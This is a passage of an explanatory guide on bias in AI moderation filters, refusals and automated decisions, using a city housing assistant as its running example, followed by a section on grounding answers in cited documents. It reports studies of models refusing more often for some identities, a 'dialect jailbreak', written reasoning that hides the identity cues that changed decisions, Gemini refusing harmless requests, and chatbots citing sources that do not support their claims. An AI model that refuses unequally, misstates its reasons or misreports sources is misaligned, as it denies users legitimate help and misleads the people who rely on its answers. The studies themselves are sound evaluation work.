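Such gaps might arise because the texts about one group are harder to judge. To rule this out, Hartmann and colleagues changed only the identity words in about 35,000 sentences. Replacing a word for a majority group with "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24, on a scale from 0 to 1. Words for Latino people mostly lowered the score compared with words for White people, which is consistent with the services missing more hate against Latino people. The swaps changed the scores from OpenAI's service the least.

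The researchers also read about 2,000 of the errors and recorded a likely cause for each. Counter-speech, which answers hate to oppose it, accounted for 6% to 9% of the causes of each service's false alarms. Reclaimed slurs accounted for up to 10%. Neutral sentences that merely mentioned a group were a more common cause for most services, at 6% to 27%. These figures describe the mix of errors, so they don't measure how often a service blocks counter-speech. Some labels may have been wrong, since the researchers judged 2% to 13% of the supposed false alarms to be hateful.

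The tests ran from March to August 2024, and the companies may have changed their services since. Perspective is being phased out (Chance and Chang, *Policy Over Purpose*, 2026). The figures are therefore a poor basis for choosing a service now, but other audits have found the same kind of error.

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested one traditional moderation service and four aimed at generative AI. The services wrongly flagged identity-related speech more often than other speech, and the reasons for the flags followed stereotypes. They were more likely to flag content about disability as self-harm or a health risk, and non-Christian content as violent or hateful. A filter like this could block a message from a tenant who mentions her disability when asking whether she qualifies for an extra bedroom.

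*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) reports that guardrails flagged too many mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans, even though organisations on different continents had trained them on different definitions of harm. People would have kept 91.3% of the content that the guardrails flagged. Part of that figure may reflect how rare harmful text is, since 85% of flags in the running example are also false.

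Filters from different suppliers also give different verdicts. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech* describes Fasching and Lelkes's test of seven systems. The systems' verdicts were fairly consistent for sentences about race, gender and sexual orientation, but much less so for sentences about education, interests and class. Protection for some groups therefore depends heavily on which filter a company buys.

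### Reclaimed slurs

People sometimes use a slur that targets their own group to show pride or friendship, which linguists call reclamation. The same sentence can be friendly from one author and hateful from another, so a filter given only the sentence may lack the information to tell which it is.

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) tested Perspective on 300 posts that contained slurs against Black people, gay people or women. Twenty-one members of these communities judged whether a filter should report each post if its author belonged to the group, and whether it should if the author did not. The study compared Perspective's score with the share of annotators who would report the post. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.14 if the author was an outsider and 0.42 if the author was Black, so Perspective in effect scored these posts as if outsiders had written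 them all. For the slur against women, its scores were slightly closer to the judgments for an author from the group.

Chance and Chang ran the same posts through eight systems based on language models, four built for moderation and four general-purpose. They measured agreement with the majority of annotators on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30 across all three slurs, and nearly all scored below zero for the n-word.

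This result is less damning than it looks because the annotators barely agreed with each other. On whether a use of the n-word was reclaimed, their agreement was slightly below chance. A majority vote among them is a weak standard, and a system could fail to match it without being worse than a typical annotator.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed example and nearly every derogatory one, so its result doesn't depend on fine judgements. This suggests that it was reacting to the slur alone. An earlier study, *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), also criticised reliance on slurs as keywords. WildGuard had one of the best balances between false alarms and misses in Hu's tests, so a filter can do well on average and still fail completely on one kind of text. However, WildGuard's developers built it to check conversations with chatbots, not social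 media posts.

### Refusals that depend on the user

A model's own refusals can also be unequal. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested whether a model refuses more often when a user states an identity or signals it through dialect. The researchers asked two open models, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B, to respond in one sentence to each of 2,219 unfinished sentences based on Wikipedia articles about gender, race, religion and politics.

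Every sentence came with six instructions. Three said the user was a Black, White or Singaporean male sales executive. The other three had no biography and were written in African American English, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) or standard English. The researchers analysed over 24,000 responses. Qwen never refused, so the refusal rates below are only for Gemma.

| Instruction | Refusals, of 2,201 | Refusal rate |
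|---|---|---|
| Says that the user is Black | 637 | 28.9% |
| Says that the user is White | 455 | 20.7% |
| Says that the user is Singaporean | 414 | 18.8% |
| African American English, no biography | 119 | 5.4% |
| Standard English, no biography | 100 | 4.5% |
| Singlish, no biography | 18 | 0.8% |

The gap between the Black and White biographies is good evidence of unequal treatment, because the two instructions differ by a single word. Haq and Saldías also report a "dialect jailbreak", in which dialect cut refusals to near zero. This is misleading for African American English, which was refused far less often than instructions with a biography but slightly more often than standard English without one. Only Singlish was refused less often than standard English without a biography, so leaving out the biography seems to explain most of the drop.

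Only 38 of these 1,743 responses were outright refusals. In the other 97.8%, the model did something like ask for the full prompt, which is a reasonable reply to half a sentence. But that doesn't explain why the model did this more often when a user said he was Black than when he said he was White.

Dialect also led to slightly less sanitised answers. The researchers used a classifier to estimate how negatively each answer portrayed people, on a scale from 0 to 1, then subtracted the estimate for the original Wikipedia text. This difference was 0.006 higher for African American English than for standard English, and 0.016 higher for Singlish. Stating a Black or Singaporean identity instead made answers less negative than stating a White identity, by 0.005 and 0.008 respectively. Differences this small would be hard for a user to notice.

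The dialect was synthetic. Haq and Saldías drafted the instructions with help from a language model and checked them against linguistic guidelines, but didn't recruit native speakers. They used one fixed instruction for each dialect and left the sentence from Wikipedia in standard English. The experiment therefore measures how the models react to a few markers such as "wif" and "leh", not how well they serve people who speak these dialects, who may write at length, switch styles or rephrase a question after a poor answer.

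The earlier *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) also used biographies of supposed users to test refusals, sending GPT-3.5 more than 225,000 requests. The model refused requests for forbidden information more often when the supposed user was young, female or Asian-American. It refused 76% of right-wing political requests from liberals but 44% of those from conservatives, and it refused left-wing requests more often when they came from conservatives. ChatGPT wrote the biographies, five for each identity, so they partly reflect its own stereotypes. For forbidden information, the refusal rate also varied between sets of biographies for the same ethnic group, which makes those demographic differences less certain. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

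The biographies are artificial, but an application can create a similar situation by remembering what users say about themselves or adding their profiles to the prompt. The housing assistant can look up a tenant's claim. If the claim record includes her ethnicity, the city should keep that field out of the prompt unless her question depends on it.

### Refusals that depend on the target

Refusals can also protect people, but they may protect some groups better than others. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) wrote 800 templates for harmful requests, such as one for a blog post saying that a group doesn't deserve education or healthcare. They filled in each template with each of 41 groups and sent the resulting 32,800 requests to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models should have refused every request, so any time a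 model complied was a miss.

Among religions, every model refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Mexicans were among the three nationalities with the highest refusal rates in every model, while Americans, Canadians and the French were among those with the lowest. All the models complied most often with requests against heterosexual people. For gender, GPT-4o showed no significant difference, but the other models refused more often when the target was transgender people than when it was men or women.

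A hateful essay about French people breaks the same rule as one about Mexicans, and refusing to write it doesn't hurt legitimate users, though a developer might reasonably give priority to groups that face more abuse. But if the developer closes the gap by making the model more sensitive to the word "French", the model may start refusing harmless requests about French people. This may already have happened to other groups, since the services that Hartmann and colleagues tested over-blocked texts about Jewish and Muslim people, among others.

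### Where the differences come from

One cause is that classifiers can learn to treat identity words as evidence of hate. Hartmann and colleagues found that 85% of the HateXplain sentences containing the neutral words they chose for marginalised groups were labelled as hate. A classifier trained on such data can reduce its training errors by relying on those words, but this also makes it miss insults that don't name their target.

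The people who write and label the training examples also influence what a classifier learns. In one hate speech dataset that Hartmann and colleagues discuss, a single author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets, and 90% of the racist tweets came from one author. A classifier trained on this dataset could learn to recognise an individual's style instead of hate speech and still score well on tweets from the same collection. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* cites research showing that classifiers reproduce their annotators' stereotypes.

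Some dialects are scarce in the text that models are first trained on. Haq and Saldías cite estimates that African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major collections. A model with so few examples is likely to be worse at separating harmful from harmless messages in that dialect, and a separate threshold can't fully correct this kind of error.

Other errors come from missing context. The annotators in Chance and colleagues' study often changed their verdict on a post when they imagined a different author, and adding training examples does not give a filter information about who wrote a post.

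### Matched pairs and results by group

In matched-pair testing, the tester changes only the detail that should make no difference. The city could ask the housing assistant whether a gift from a church counts as income, then ask the same about a gift from a mosque. Hao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models*, write the requirement as:

r(x) − r(x′) ≤ e

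In their version, r is the rate of harmful responses, x is a prompt, x′ is its matched version and e is the largest acceptable gap. To test for over-blocking, the city can redefine r as the rate at which the filter flags the text. It should also ignore the sign of the difference, because a large gap matters in either direction.

A single pair of prompts can mislead because refusal rates can change with wording alone. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) had seven models adopt 162 personas and found that refusal rates varied sharply even between personas that meant the same thing. It also used 30 wordings of "a helpful assistant" to measure the effect of phrasing when no identity is involved. The city could likewise write each question in several ways and check whether the gap between groups exceeds the gaps between wordings. Speakers of the dialect should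 write the dialect versions.

Matched pairs can show that a filter reacts to a word, but the city needs error rates by group on real conversations to know how many tenants the filter affects. At the rates in the running example, 500 harmless conversations from each group would produce about 15 false alarms for dialect speakers and two or three for the other group. A sample of that size is large enough to detect a sixfold difference, but far too small to distinguish 0.5% from 0.7%.

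Miss rates are harder to compare because only about 40 harmful conversations a month are in the dialect, and the filter misses four of them. To compare them, the city would have to add harmful test cases written by dialect speakers. It should also publish each group's error rates as well as the gap between them, because a filter that wrongly flagged 3% of conversations in both groups would have no gap but would be worse for most tenants.

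### Changing thresholds

Hartmann and colleagues' results support the earlier warning about unchecked thresholds. On ToxiGen, Perspective missed 75.4% of hateful texts at the threshold the researchers used. Yet it would score a randomly chosen hateful text above a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught more of the implicit hate. The researchers want suppliers to give much more detailed advice on choosing thresholds.

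Changing the threshold for everybody does less for fairness between groups. Suppose the city adopts the high threshold from the earlier example, where the filter raises 200 false alarms instead of 998. If the false alarm rate in the dialect remained six times the rate elsewhere, the rates would be about 0.6% in the dialect and 0.1% elsewhere. About 480 fewer dialect conversations a month would trigger a false alarm. But the filter would also miss 60 harmful answers a month instead of 20, and some of those would go to tenants who use the dialect.

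### Speaker, purpose and appeals

A filter's policy can include exceptions based on why somebody used a word. For example, the housing assistant's policy could allow a tenant to quote a slur when she reports abuse by a neighbour. The purpose is usually clear from the conversation, so the filter can apply this exception without information about her race. Exceptions based on the speaker's identity are harder to apply, because the filter can't verify that a user belongs to a group, and a hostile user can make the same claim.

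Chance and Chang tested whether such guidance helps by adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. The definitions improved results for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma but worsened them for Llama 3 and WildChat. ShieldGemma improved most: its F1 score for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But its average violation score fell by 0.13 for posts with reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for posts with derogatory ones, so much of the gain came from being more lenient overall. A city that adds an exception to its policy should therefore check whether the filter now misses more real abuse.

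Appeals let a person correct mistakes that no written rule anticipated. The application has to tell the tenant that a filter stopped her message, offer her a simple way to reach a caseworker, and keep the corrected cases for later testing. But appealing takes time, and she may give up if she finds official forms difficult or distrusts the benefits office. If dialect speakers appeal less often, the record of appeals will make the filter look fairer than it is. The record will also include few cases that the filter should have stopped but didn't, because tenants rarely appeal against an answer they received.

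### Collecting or inferring identity

Reporting errors by group requires some information about who belongs to which group, but there are good reasons not to collect it. A record of tenants' race, religion or sexuality could leak, or another department could use it against them. Software that infers identity from writing would put people in categories they hadn't chosen and would often be wrong, since many Black people don't write in African American English. A label stored with a tenant's account could also end up in the model's prompt and affect its answers, as the biographies did in Haq and Saldías's experiment.

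But without any such information, the city could not discover the 3% false alarm rate, and the tenants affected would continue to lose legitimate answers. The city can also limit the data it collects. Reviewers can label the dialect of a sample of conversations without recording who wrote them. For characteristics that don't show in the text, the city can invite volunteers, store their details separately from their claims and publish only totals. Volunteers may not be typical, however. Only 21 of the 54 people who signed up for Chance and colleagues' study completed the annotations.

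This reply works well for occasional tests but poorly for separate thresholds in live use, which would require the application to classify every tenant or every message. Separate thresholds also wouldn't improve the filter's understanding of the dialect. The city would do better to pay dialect speakers to write and label new training examples, which could reduce both kinds of error without recording any tenant's identity.

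## Reducing bias in what an application produces

Even if filters and refusals treated every tenant alike, the housing assistant's answers could still favour some of them. Suppose the city also wants the assistant to recommend who should get an emergency payment towards overdue rent. The assistant might recommend fewer payments for tenants with Somali names. A content filter would not stop this, because a polite "not recommended" contains no harmful content.

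Builders use four patterns to reduce bias in an application's output. They instruct the model not to discriminate, remove identity details from its input, rewrite prompts so that the results show a wider range of people, or make the model apply fixed criteria.

### One application, two names

To test whether any of these patterns works, the city can again use matched pairs, for example by submitting the same application for an emergency payment under the names Anna Clark and Amina Warsame. Only pairs that get different recommendations from the assistant affect the gap between the groups.

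*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) ran this test on 14 models acting as hiring managers. Each model received 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for real American job postings and decided whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. The profiles in a pair were identical except that one had a name typical of White Americans and the other a name typical of Black Americans. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, invited only the candidate with the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the candidate with the Black-sounding name in 443.

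gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

standard error = √(953 + 443 − (953 − 443)² ÷ 24,024) ÷ 24,024 = 0.155 points

95% interval = 2.12 ± 1.96 × 0.155 = 1.82 to 2.43 points

This formula treats the pairs as independent, although four came from each posting. Gao and colleagues accounted for this by repeatedly resampling whole postings and got the same interval.

A city would probably run a much smaller test. With 300 pairs and the same rates, it could expect about 12 pairs to favour one group and 6 to favour the other. The gap would be 2.0 points, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.8, so the city couldn't tell whether the assistant was biased. With 2,000 pairs, the interval would run from about 1 to 3 points.

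The gap understates how often a name affected the decision. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its decision in 1,396 pairs, or 5.8%, but most of those changes cancelled each other out. Some of the changes may have had nothing to do with race, since any small edit can change a borderline decision.

Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. The apparent reversal since 2023 depends on a single old model, but the results are a good reason to test for bias in both directions.

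The direction of the bias can also depend on the task. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five models, mostly small or old, estimated salaries from 2,484 résumés. The estimates were 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male version of a résumé than for the female one. The versions also differed in descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, and these differences explained part of the gap.

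Some audits find almost no difference between groups. Wang, Clark and Peña (2026), in *Equitable Intelligence in Practice*, sent library enquiries signed with different names to three small open models. Classifiers couldn't tell from the wording of the replies which racial or ethnic group the name suggested, and the only difference by sex, in one model and one setting, came from a salutation. Answering tenants' questions is more like this task than like hiring, so the result is mildly reassuring for the assistant's ordinary work. But the test didn't measure accuracy, which can differ even when replies are worded similarly.

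### Instructions not to discriminate

The easiest of the four patterns to apply is an extra sentence in the system instructions. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested such sentences in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, using 70 kinds of hypothetical decision written with a language model's help. Discrimination fell significantly when the prompt included a statement that discrimination is illegal, or an instruction to think about how to avoid it before deciding.

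In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) confirmed that anti-bias instructions work in simple hiring tests. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture. Under the same instructions, interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points.

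Small changes to the task had hard-to-predict effects. With Meta's company description in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning, but returned when the prompt also asked them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and found no mention of either in its written reasoning. A caseworker who read the assistant's explanations one at a time would probably find them all acceptable.

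All of these realistic tests included an anti-bias instruction, so they show that bias can persist despite one, but not how large the gaps would have been without it. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) compared results with and without an instruction, using Japanese résumés and five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without the instruction, candidates with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale than identical candidates with male names. When the prompt told the models to disregard name and gender completely, the gap was 0.14 points, and the change was not statistically significant. The study tested only one wording, so another might work better.

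Assigning the model a fair-minded role was no more dependable. Keita and colleagues told the models to act as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior expert with formal fairness training who used standard pay frameworks. The models gave men higher estimates in both roles, and the expert role widened the gap in some models and narrowed it in others.

*RupeeBias* by Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, for advice on pay and prices in India. When prompts differed only in an identity such as caste, religion or region, the answers differed by 20.2% on average. This figure isn't comparable with the 2.12-point hiring gap because it counts every difference as positive, so random variation raises the average instead of cancelling out.

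An instruction can reduce the average gap while moving individual decisions further from those the model would make without knowing the person's identity. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave two models 65 yes-or-no cases, with and without the person's race and gender, and compared the log-odds of a "yes" in the two versions. The table gives the average distance from the model's "blind" answer, the one it gave without race and gender, so lower is better.

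| What the prompt added | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| A redacted copy, with a request to forget the original | 7.25 | 3.81 |

A distance of 3.85 means that the odds of a "yes" changed by a factor of about 47, although this may not change the decision if the model was already almost certain. The three plain instructions reduced the differences between groups somewhat, but a tenant could get a different recommendation because the prompt mentioned discrimination, even if the assistant treated all groups equally on average.

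An instruction is still worth including because it takes almost no effort to add, but the city should test it with the full prompt that the assistant will use. A short test prompt could give the same false reassurance as the simple hiring tests.

### Editing the model's activations

Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the model's internal activations. They compared average activations for inputs that signalled different races or genders, and used the difference to find a direction associated with each attribute. While the model ran, software moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

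v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the original list of activations, u is the direction (with length 1), and b is the midpoint. If the two groups averaged 2 and 6 along the direction, the midpoint would be 4. If v were at 5.5 along the direction, the software would move it to 4 and leave everything unrelated to that direction unchanged.

This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1 point. The researchers had found the directions using invented scenarios, but the edit also worked on real résumés, including some where the only clue to race was a college affiliation. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

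The edit requires access to the model's internals, so a city that uses a model through an ordinary API can't apply it. The tests covered only Black and White candidates and two genders, so a city would need to find and test new directions for the other groups it serves.

### Removing identity details

An application can instead remove names, pronouns and similar identifiers before the model receives the text, so that they can't affect its output. Software replaces them with neutral words and keeps the originals for the final letter.

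Hoffstedde and colleagues used an automatic filter that found every candidate's name. This made the male and female versions of each résumé identical, so the gap had to disappear apart from random variation. The result confirms that the filter worked, but doesn't show that a résumé contains no other clues to gender.

The filter also unexpectedly led GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the requests in which a "private person" marker had replaced the name. A more ordinary placeholder, such as "the applicant", might avoid this, but the city would have to check for refusals as well as bias.

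Even without a name, a résumé can reveal a candidate's ethnicity and gender through other details. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) created 4,100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore. Most included languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with a particular ethnicity and gender. Models could identify both almost perfectly, and could identify ethnicity from languages alone. Across 18 models, résumés with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men generally did best, while those associated with Malay and Indian candidates did worst.

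The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, which probably made identification easier than with ordinary résumés. Some details could also matter for the job. Membership of a robotics club, for example, may suggest technical skill. But in a separate test of four models, only the stated language differed, and the Chinese-associated version still won most often, although no job required a particular language.

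Removing every possible clue would make many applications useless. A disability may entitle a tenant to an extra bedroom, and her language determines how the assistant should reply. For emergency payments, the city could send the model only the facts its rules require, such as the rent owed and the date of an eviction notice. The city should test the remaining text by changing details such as a place of worship, as well as names.

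Christian and Mazor tried a version of this in which the model can call a fresh copy of itself. The copy receives the case without race or gender and returns a decision, which the original model can accept or override. When the researchers supplied properly redacted cases, both models tested mostly accepted the copy's decision. Overall, this brought their answers closer to the blind ones than they were with no safeguard. The models were less reliable at redacting cases themselves. GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 18% to 33% of its redacted cases, depending on the instruction.

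For the housing assistant, a simpler design would have ordinary software redact the case and use the model's answer directly. The model could not then override the blind decision.

### Rewriting prompts to diversify output

Redaction doesn't help with a request such as "draw a doctor", which contains no identity to remove. If an image generator responds with a White man nearly every time, the application can add words to the prompt before the generator receives it. For example, it might ask for a woman in half of the images. The user usually sees the resulting image but not the added words.

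The best-known failure of diversified output came in February 2024, when Google's Gemini produced images such as Black and Asian soldiers in Second World War German uniforms. In a blog post that month, Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but hadn't accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

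Outside observers blamed hidden changes to users' prompts. Google's post mentioned only tuning, so we can't tell from it how much those changes contributed to the failure. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people, then began restoring the feature that August with a newer image model.

A rule that diversifies every picture of people will be wrong for some requests. A safer rule would apply only when the user has left the person's identity open, and would not change requests for a named person or a specific historical setting. The application could also show users the rewritten prompt and let them undo the change.

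The builder still has to decide what a fair range is. If 10% of a country's nurses were men, a set of 100 images of nurses could include 10 men to match the workforce or 50 to represent both sexes equally. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a system that makes this choice explicit. For each occupation, GPT-4o lists demographic groups and their proportions, along with its sources and its confidence, and the system logs all of this. If confidence is low or statistics are missing, the system defaults to an equal spread of skin tones.

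The log lets an auditor compare the images with a stated target, which is impossible when the target is hidden. But GPT-4o may get the statistics or sources wrong, so a person should check them. A builder could also choose a target that heavily favours one group, and the system would record that choice without checking whether it was fair.

### Fixed criteria and ambiguous cases

Builders can give a model fixed criteria for decisions about people instead of asking for an overall judgement. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined a task that already had such criteria. Eleven models read transcripts of invented emergency calls and assigned each one of five priority levels, from no police response to an immediate specialised one. The prompt included a definition of each level and an instruction to consider only the incident.

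The researchers wrote 15 pairs of calls in English and Mandarin. The two calls in each pair differed only in a cue to religion, race or gender, such as a headscarf or the description "Black man". Each model assessed each version 30 times with slightly different opening and closing phrases, which produced 19,800 outputs.

Six of the pairs described violence in progress, and in these the cue moved the average priority by only 0.015 levels. In the other nine, which included an abandoned bag and a man loitering near a monument, the average shift was 0.207 levels. All 34 combinations of model, call and language that shifted by at least half a level came from these nine pairs.

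The shifts didn't follow a single stereotype. In English, a sign that the person was Muslim raised the priority of the abandoned bag by an average of 0.39 levels but lowered that of the man at the monument by 0.23. Shifts related to gender were about twice as large in Mandarin as in English, while those related to race were about half as large. A city that tested its assistant only in English could therefore miss much of the bias experienced by tenants who use other languages.

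Guey and colleagues conclude that bias concentrates in ambiguous cases. This is plausible, but all six clear cases were also violent, so the test can't fully separate the effect of clarity from that of severity. One of the nine less clear calls was about a woman asking for directions, which Guey and colleagues treated as a non-emergency. The test also used only 15 scenarios, and running the models on them repeatedly doesn't add to that number.

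The audit shows that definitions such as "potentially dangerous" still allow bias. Better criteria would depend on facts that two people could check and agree on. The audit didn't test a version without criteria, so it can't show how much the criteria helped.

For an emergency payment, the model could answer separate questions about whether the tenant owes at least one month's rent and whether she has an eviction notice that takes effect within 14 days. It would answer each with yes, no or unclear and quote the supporting passage. Ordinary software would recommend a payment if both answers were yes, and send any application with an unclear answer to a caseworker. The model would have no opportunity to judge whether a tenant seemed deserving.

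This design can still be unfair. The model may misread applications written in a dialect more often, and a rule that requires a formal notice excludes tenants whose landlords threaten them only in conversation. Escalation also causes delay, and caseworkers may have biases of their own. The city should therefore record how often each group's applications go to a caseworker, how long those applications wait and what the caseworker decides.

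### Why run-time checks miss unfair treatment

Bias usually becomes visible only when somebody compares many answers, whereas a filter can detect a slur in a single answer. If all 100 pictures of doctors show men, that suggests a problem, even though any one of them would be unremarkable. Similarly, an assistant may give a sensible reason for recommending against an emergency payment even if it would have approved the same application under another name.

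Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, applies this distinction to an invented purchasing agent. Two of the agent's rules are that it may order only from approved suppliers and that a person must approve purchases above €5,000. Koch rates both as highly suitable for enforcement at run time, because software can check the supplier's number or the price before the agent acts.

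A third rule requires the ranking of suppliers to be fair, explainable and open to challenge. Koch rates it "low", because nobody can turn it into a precise software test without first settling what fairness means. Koch instead recommends careful design of the ranking method, regular audits and human review of exceptions. The case study illustrates a method and doesn't test whether these measures produce fairer rankings.

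Software can keep running totals, such as the share of each group that the assistant recommends for payment. But a gap between groups may reflect real differences in rent arrears, and equal shares can hide bias if one group has greater need. The city can use the totals to decide when to investigate, and then use matched pairs to test whether the assistant responds to identity itself.

Software can partly overcome the limits of run-time checks by repeating a model's decision under different conditions, which is impossible with a human official. The application could submit each case under two names and send it to a caseworker if the recommendation changed. At GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate in the hiring test, about 58 of every 1,000 cases would go to a caseworker. The check would also double the number of model calls and miss bias triggered by details the application didn't change.

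## Grounding answers in retrieved documents

A test that compares an assistant's answers to different tenants won't catch a false answer they all receive, such as the same invented deadline for Anna Clark and Amina Warsame. The usual remedy for false answers is grounding, which means basing an answer on supplied documents and showing the reader which ones. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare this to switching from a closed-book exam to an open-book one, because the model can read the rule rather than recall it.

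### From a question to a cited answer

The housing assistant already searches the city's rules by meaning and adds the closest passages to the prompt. How well this works depends partly on how the software splits the documents into passages. If the passages are too long, the model has to find one relevant sentence among many. If they are too short, a rule can end up in one passage and its exception in the next. The software stores each passage in an index, with labels such as its date and the area it covers.

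A search by meaning can match a question about an adult son to a passage about "non-dependants", which a keyword search would miss. A keyword search is better for exact terms, such as a form number, so some applications use both. Software then ranks the results, removes passages with the wrong date or area, and puts the best few into the prompt. Adding more passages can make the answer worse. Models often overlook relevant text in the middle of a long input, according to *SoK*, a survey of retrieval systems (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026).

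The instructions tell the model to answer only from these passages and to put a passage number after each claim. Software then turns each number into a link. As with any instruction, the model may not comply. It can add a claim from its training and attach a passage number to that too.

The application should therefore check the draft answer before the tenant sees it. Software splits the draft into claims. A second model receives each claim with the passage it cites, and classifies the passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. The application can then delete an unsupported claim, search again or decline to answer. If it declines, it shows the tenant a message saying that it couldn't find an answer and explaining how to reach the benefits office.

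The checker is another filter, so it will also reject some sound answers and pass some unsound ones. If it rejected 5% of sound answers and the assistant abstained each time, 4,990 of the 99,800 harmless conversations a month would end without an answer.

### A real source that doesn't support the answer

Suppose the tenant whose adult son is moving in mentions that he is taking an evening course. Under the city's rule 14, housing benefit falls by 10% when another adult moves in, unless that adult is a full-time student. The assistant cites rule 14 and tells her that her benefit won't fall, because her son is a student.

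- Does the source exist? Yes. The link works and leads to the current rule 14.
- Does it support the claim? No. The exemption covers only full-time students.
- Is the claim right? No. Her benefit will fall by 10%, and if she relies on the answer she may have to repay money later.

Software that only tested the link would pass this answer. The table shows that the three questions can also have other combinations of answers.

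| What the assistant tells her | What it cites | Exists? | Supports the claim? | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change, because he is a student | Current rule 14 | Yes | No | No |
| No change, because he is a student | Last year's rule 14, which exempted all students | Yes | Yes | No |
| A 10% cut | A rule about reporting deadlines | Yes | No | Yes |
| A 10% cut | A "rule 41" that the city never wrote | No | No | Yes |
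| A 10% cut, because he isn't a full-time student | Current rule 14 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Magesh and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it is false or if it cites a source that doesn't support it, so only the answer in the last row would pass. They class a correct answer without a citation as incomplete, since it makes no false claim about a source. Computer scientists often use "grounded" more loosely, to mean that an answer matches the documents the model received. By that definition, the answer in the second row is grounded, although relying on it would cost the tenant money.

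Companies have defined "hallucination" in ways that favor their products. LexisNexis advertised its linked legal citations as free of hallucinations, but Magesh and colleagues found this true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. A tool could meet that standard while citing cases that are irrelevant to the question.

### Where the errors arise

When the collection has no relevant document, the assistant should abstain, but models can treat missing information as evidence that the answer is no. In a test of news chatbots described below, Perplexity found no coverage by a Georgian broadcaster of whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, yet it answered that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't. The housing assistant could make the same mistake if it found no mention of lodgers in the passages it retrieved and told a tenant that she needn't report one.

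Outdated documents cause errors that are harder to notice, because the citation may fully support the answer. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The chatbots answered many of them accurately, but sometimes presented old information as current or did not account for a policy change. The city can reduce this risk by removing a rule from the index on the day it expires.

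Documents can also conflict. If a city leaflet contradicts a national regulation, the application needs a rule for which one prevails, because a text's similarity to the question doesn't show how much authority it has. Magesh and colleagues found that legal research tools often handled this poorly. One produced an answer saying that Nebraska's highest court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. They also suggest that a model may apply a general rule that was common in its training data even when the retrieved text contains an exception.

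A relevant passage may not contain all the information needed for an answer. For example, Rule 14 might refer to a separate definition of "full-time student", and the need for that definition may not be clear until the model has read the rule. Mishra and colleagues describe agents that search again after reading the first results. However, extra searches take time, and a mistake in an early step can cause errors in later ones. If the agent searches the open web, each search also adds text that may contain hidden hostile instructions.

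A model can misread a passage even when it has retrieved the right one. One legal tool attributed a defendant's argument to the court that had rejected it. In the news test, ChatGPT wrote that researchers had analysed 219 extreme weather events in 2024 and that climate change had intensified 25 of them. The cited source recorded 219 weather disasters, but researchers had enough information to investigate only 29. The correct share was therefore 25 of 29, or 86%, not the 11% the answer implied. Both 25 and 219 appear in the source, so a checker that only looked for matching figures would have approved the sentence.

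### Legal research tools

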